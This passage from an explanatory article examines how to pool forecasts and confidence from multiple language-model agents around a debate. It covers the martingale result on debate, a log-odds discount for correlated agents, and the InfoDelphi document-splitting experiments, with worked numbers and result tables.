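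In all six rows of the table, debate narrowed the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. For Qwen on the multiple-choice questions, the gap fell from 4.2 percentage points to 1.4. Giving more weight to confident agents therefore does less to favor right answers after a debate.

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found that confidence was also a weak guide to correctness in a much stronger model. Three copies of GPT-5.5 with different roles read the same text and debated for two rounds whether it supported a claim. Their second-round confidence had a correlation of 0.69 with their first-round confidence, but only 0.10 with being right. Answers given with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

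Debate improved one measure in Ji's test, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one. It rose from 0.535 to 0.606, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The loss that Bertalanič and Fortuna found may therefore not apply to every model, but even after debate, confidence was still a weak signal of which answers were right.

Ji also measured how much the second-round arguments differed in meaning from the first-round ones, and found that the second round typically added very little. This measure could miss a small but decisive correction, such as one changed date. Still, it makes sense that agents that use the same model and read the same text have little new to tell each other.

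### What convergence does to each pooling rule

Suppose the three models with means of 8, 10 and 12 talk and all settle on 10, each keeping a standard deviation of 2. The linear pool's 90% interval narrows from 5.8–14.2 to 6.7–13.3, and the union of the models' 90% intervals narrows from 4.7–15.3 to the same range. The pooled mean is still 10, so the forecast is no more accurate than before.

Quantile averaging and the majority vote already gave 6.7–13.3, so their intervals don't change. Those intervals would narrow too if agreeing led the agents to report smaller standard deviations.

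Extremizing is harder to justify after a debate. If the debate raises the error correlation among ten calibrated forecasts from 0.5 to 0.95, the right extremizing factor in the simple model of correlated clues drops from 1.8 to 1.05. A pooled forecast of 80% should become 81%, but a fixed factor of $\sqrt3$ would raise it to 92%.

A correction fitted on past outcomes can account for the effect of debate on confidence, as long as those outcomes come from the same kind of debate. An extremizing factor fitted to separate forecasts would extremize too much after a debate, and a widening factor fitted to the union of their intervals would widen too little.

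### Why talking may not raise expected accuracy

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical explanation for why debate often fails to improve answers. In the paper's model, an agent's belief is a tally for each possible answer. The agent picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to its tally, then sees everyone's answers and adds one to the tally for each.

Suppose the tally has $S$ marks and a share $p$ of them are for the right answer. If $N$ agents draw from it, $Np$ of them are right on average, so the expected share after the update is

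$$\frac{Sp + Np}{S+N} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. A particular debate may move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but on average their belief in the right answer stays the same.

For example, suppose five agents each start with three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right with probability 0.6. If four of them answer correctly in the first round, everyone's belief in the right answer rises to 0.7. If only one does, it falls to 0.4. A majority vote in the first round is right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for a single agent. A vote after one round of debate is right slightly less often, 67% of the time, because every second-round answer depends on the same first-round answers.

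Choi and colleagues found that beliefs stayed essentially flat in their experiments with language models as well. They also extended the theorem to agents with different beliefs, using a group-wide measure in place of each agent's own belief.

As Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, the basic result assumes that all agents start with the same beliefs, see all the answers and weight them equally. The last assumption seems the most questionable. The model's agents only count answers, so a good argument moves them no more than a bad one. If real agents can recognize a sound argument, right answers will carry more weight and the average belief in them will rise.

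Confidence could have the same effect if right answers come with higher confidence. Zhu and colleagues trained models to state calibrated confidence and use it when revising, and started debates from a more varied set of answers. Their methods beat majority voting and ordinary debate on six benchmarks. Their proof that variety helps is less informative, because it assumes that a debate is at least as likely to succeed when it starts with more distinct answers. *Breaking the Martingale Curse* tries to get around the theorem in another way, by having agents make predictions about their peers.

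Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, had two different models share their confidence during debates. On a general-knowledge test, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B reached 83.3% accuracy when they shared recalibrated confidence and 78.3% when they shared none. Llama alone scored 82.0%, so much of the gain came from avoiding the loss caused by ordinary debate. The pair also reached agreement more often, which is fine if the user wants one answer but makes the final agreement less useful as a measure of uncertainty.

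### Adding up the confidence of two agents

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) develops a rule for pooling confidence after a debate. Two agents answer a question, read each other's reasoning once, and answer again. This produces four answers, each with a confidence level, but the user needs a single answer and the probability that it is right.

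The researchers tested 30 pairs of open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of questions. They measured confidence in two ways, by asking the model and by using the probabilities it gave to the words in its answer. Before pooling, they calibrated each model's confidence on questions with known answers.

The first step chooses between each agent's original and revised answers. It keeps the revised answer only if the agent's confidence, measured in log-odds, has risen by more than a fitted threshold. This rule is meant to stop an agent from replacing a good answer with one it is no more confident in.

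The second step combines the two remaining answers. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the log-odds of the agents' confidence. If the agents agree, the log-odds that their answer is right are

$$L = w(L_1 + L_2).$$

If the two agents disagree, the rule picks the more confident agent's answer and uses $w|L_1 - L_2|$ instead. The discount $w$ is the same for every question. With $w = 1$, the rule treats the agents as independent sources of evidence.

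Suppose both agents are 80% confident in the same answer. Each has odds of 4 to 1, so adding their log-odds gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. If the second agent is only repeating what it learned from the first, this counts the same evidence twice. Discounting the summed log-odds by half, which is the same as averaging them, brings the odds back to 4 to 1 and the probability to 0.80.

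Elahi and colleagues fitted the discount separately for each pair of models, each measure of confidence and each of two versions of the gating rule. The discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases. Its median was 0.65, which would give the two agents in the example a pooled confidence of 0.86. On average, the discount lowered the calibration error from 10.0 to 5.5 percentage points with word probabilities and from 11.2 to 6.3 with self-reported confidence. The table shows the self-reported results for each set of questions.

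| Questions | Calibration error, no discount | Calibration error, discounted | Brier score, no discount | Brier score, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no reading questions | 8.5 | 5.5 | 0.138 | 0.133 |
| Author's stance, first dataset | 13.5 | 7.1 | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| Author's stance, second dataset | 8.7 | 4.2 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
| Hate speech | 8.8 | 4.3 | 0.241 | 0.234 |
| College exams | 17.0 | 10.3 | 0.242 | 0.224 |

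The exam questions still had the largest error after discounting. There were also only 195 of them for fitting, compared with about 1,000 or more for each of the other question sets.

The discount doesn't change the ranking of the answers, because multiplying all the log-odds by the same positive number preserves their order. A user who checks the least confident answers first would therefore check the same ones. But the discounted probabilities give a better idea of how many answers need checking.

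Elahi and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to dependence between the agents. For two agreeing agents, a discount of 0.65 is the same as multiplying the mean of their log-odds by 1.3, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.54 in the simple model of correlated clues. But the discount probably corrects other problems too, so although it is a good correction, it is a poor measure of dependence. The gate keeps revised answers only when confidence has risen, which selects for confidence that is too high by chance. The rule for disagreement also assumes that exactly one agent is right, although both can be wrong when there are more than two options.

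A simpler method is to report one agent's recalibrated confidence after the debate. With self-reported confidence, this had a lower average calibration error than the discounted rule (3.4 points against 6.3) but a worse Brier score (0.214 against 0.202), so the single agent's confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

The most useful test left out the debate and added up the confidence of the two original answers. The score was the average accuracy of the remaining answers as the least confident ones were removed. The full rule beat the version without debate by a median of 0.08 percentage points with word probabilities, which was not significant, and 0.45 points with self-reported confidence, which was significant. These differences are tiny, although Elahi and colleagues describe the version without debate as substantially less effective. Keeping the gate but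 leaving out the addition lowered the score much more, by 4.11 and 2.07 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining two agents' confidence, which doesn't require a debate.

### Giving agents different documents

The case for debate is stronger when each agent knows something the others don't. Li and colleagues built their forecasting system, InfoDelphi, around this idea. It ranks the documents for a question by how closely their words match the question's, then gives the top half to all three agents. It splits the rest among them without overlap, so each agent starts with about two thirds of the documents.

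In the first round, each agent writes a forecast and an argument that cites its documents. The other agents then receive the argument and the full text of the cited documents, but no probabilities or yes/no predictions. In the second round, each agent gives a new forecast, and the system averages the three. The Brier scores below are from before the system shrinks this average towards a base rate.

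| Documents | What the agents exchange | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same for all | Arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Partly different | Arguments only (InfoDelphi) | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |
| Partly different | Probabilities only | 0.1687 | not given |
| Partly different | Nothing (one round) | 0.1698 | not given |

Li and colleagues conclude that the different documents are the main source of the gain, but only the FutureX results support this. On FutureX, splitting the documents improves the score by 0.0214, while hiding the probabilities hardly helps. On PolyGym, hiding the probabilities accounts for almost the whole improvement from 0.1815 to 0.1647, and splitting the documents adds only 0.0002. Both features seem worth keeping, but we can't tell from these results which will matter more on new questions.

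Discussion added little on PolyGym. The average of the first-round forecasts scored 0.1698, and the second round improved this by 0.0051, which was not significant. Distributing the documents at random also made no significant difference (0.1665), so the ranking step doesn't seem to matter much.

The exchange helped in one example, a question about whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" during a television appearance. Two agents relied on an interview in which she had used the word and gave forecasts of 68% and 72%. The third said 22%, because a particular word is unlikely to come up in one short appearance. After reading this argument, the first two dropped to 28% and 24%. She did not say the word. In an ordinary debate with the same documents and visible probabilities, the agents settled on 68%.

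In another example, agents estimated the probability that the American football player Jaelan Phillips would be traded before a deadline. Their estimates began at 18%, 18% and 27%, and ended at 12%, 14% and 14%. He was traded, but none of the documents mentioned a possible trade. Agents can agree more closely after a discussion simply because they are all missing the same fact.

Across all the questions, agents with different documents kept more of their disagreement than agents with the same ones. Among agents with the same documents, disagreement fell by about three quarters after one exchange, and errors became almost perfectly correlated.

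### Before or after the debate

If the agents share a model and the same evidence, pooling their forecasts from before the debate is usually better. Debate improved the Fermi estimates by less than 1% and added almost nothing to the combined confidence in Elahi and colleagues' test. On the arithmetic problems, the accuracy of Ministral's team fell from 28% before the debate to 21% after it. The earlier forecasts also preserve disagreement that the debate would hide. Most of this evidence comes from small models, so stronger ones may gain more from discussion.

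First answers can be poor, though. In the first round, Qwen's ten agents produced at least one right answer to only 40% of the arithmetic problems, so no vote on those answers could have scored higher than 40%. After each agent revised alone, the team was right 61% of the time. When revising helps this much, each agent should revise separately before its forecast goes into the pool.

Final forecasts are the better choice when the agents have exchanged new documents, or when debate has improved their answers on past questions. The effect of debate can vary a lot by task. In Elahi and colleagues' test, debate raised a standard accuracy score by 4.4 points on the college exams but lowered it by 3.3 to 8.2 points on the other four sets of questions.

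Counting the final forecasts as extra votes alongside the first ones is risky because each final forecast already contains much of the earlier evidence. Elahi and colleagues tried a weighted vote over all four answers from their two agents. Even with fitted weights, the vote's calibration error before a final correction was about 20 percentage points, twice that of their undiscounted rule.

The agents' first forecasts are still worth saving along with their final ones, because they give a better idea of how much the agents disagreed. If the final forecasts are more accurate, they should set the center of the pooled forecast. Its width, or the slope for a yes/no question, should come from the outcomes of past debates with the same models and the same rules for sharing evidence, rather than from the spread of either set. Without such outcomes, the log-odds mean of the final forecasts, with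 no extremizing, is a reasonable starting point.
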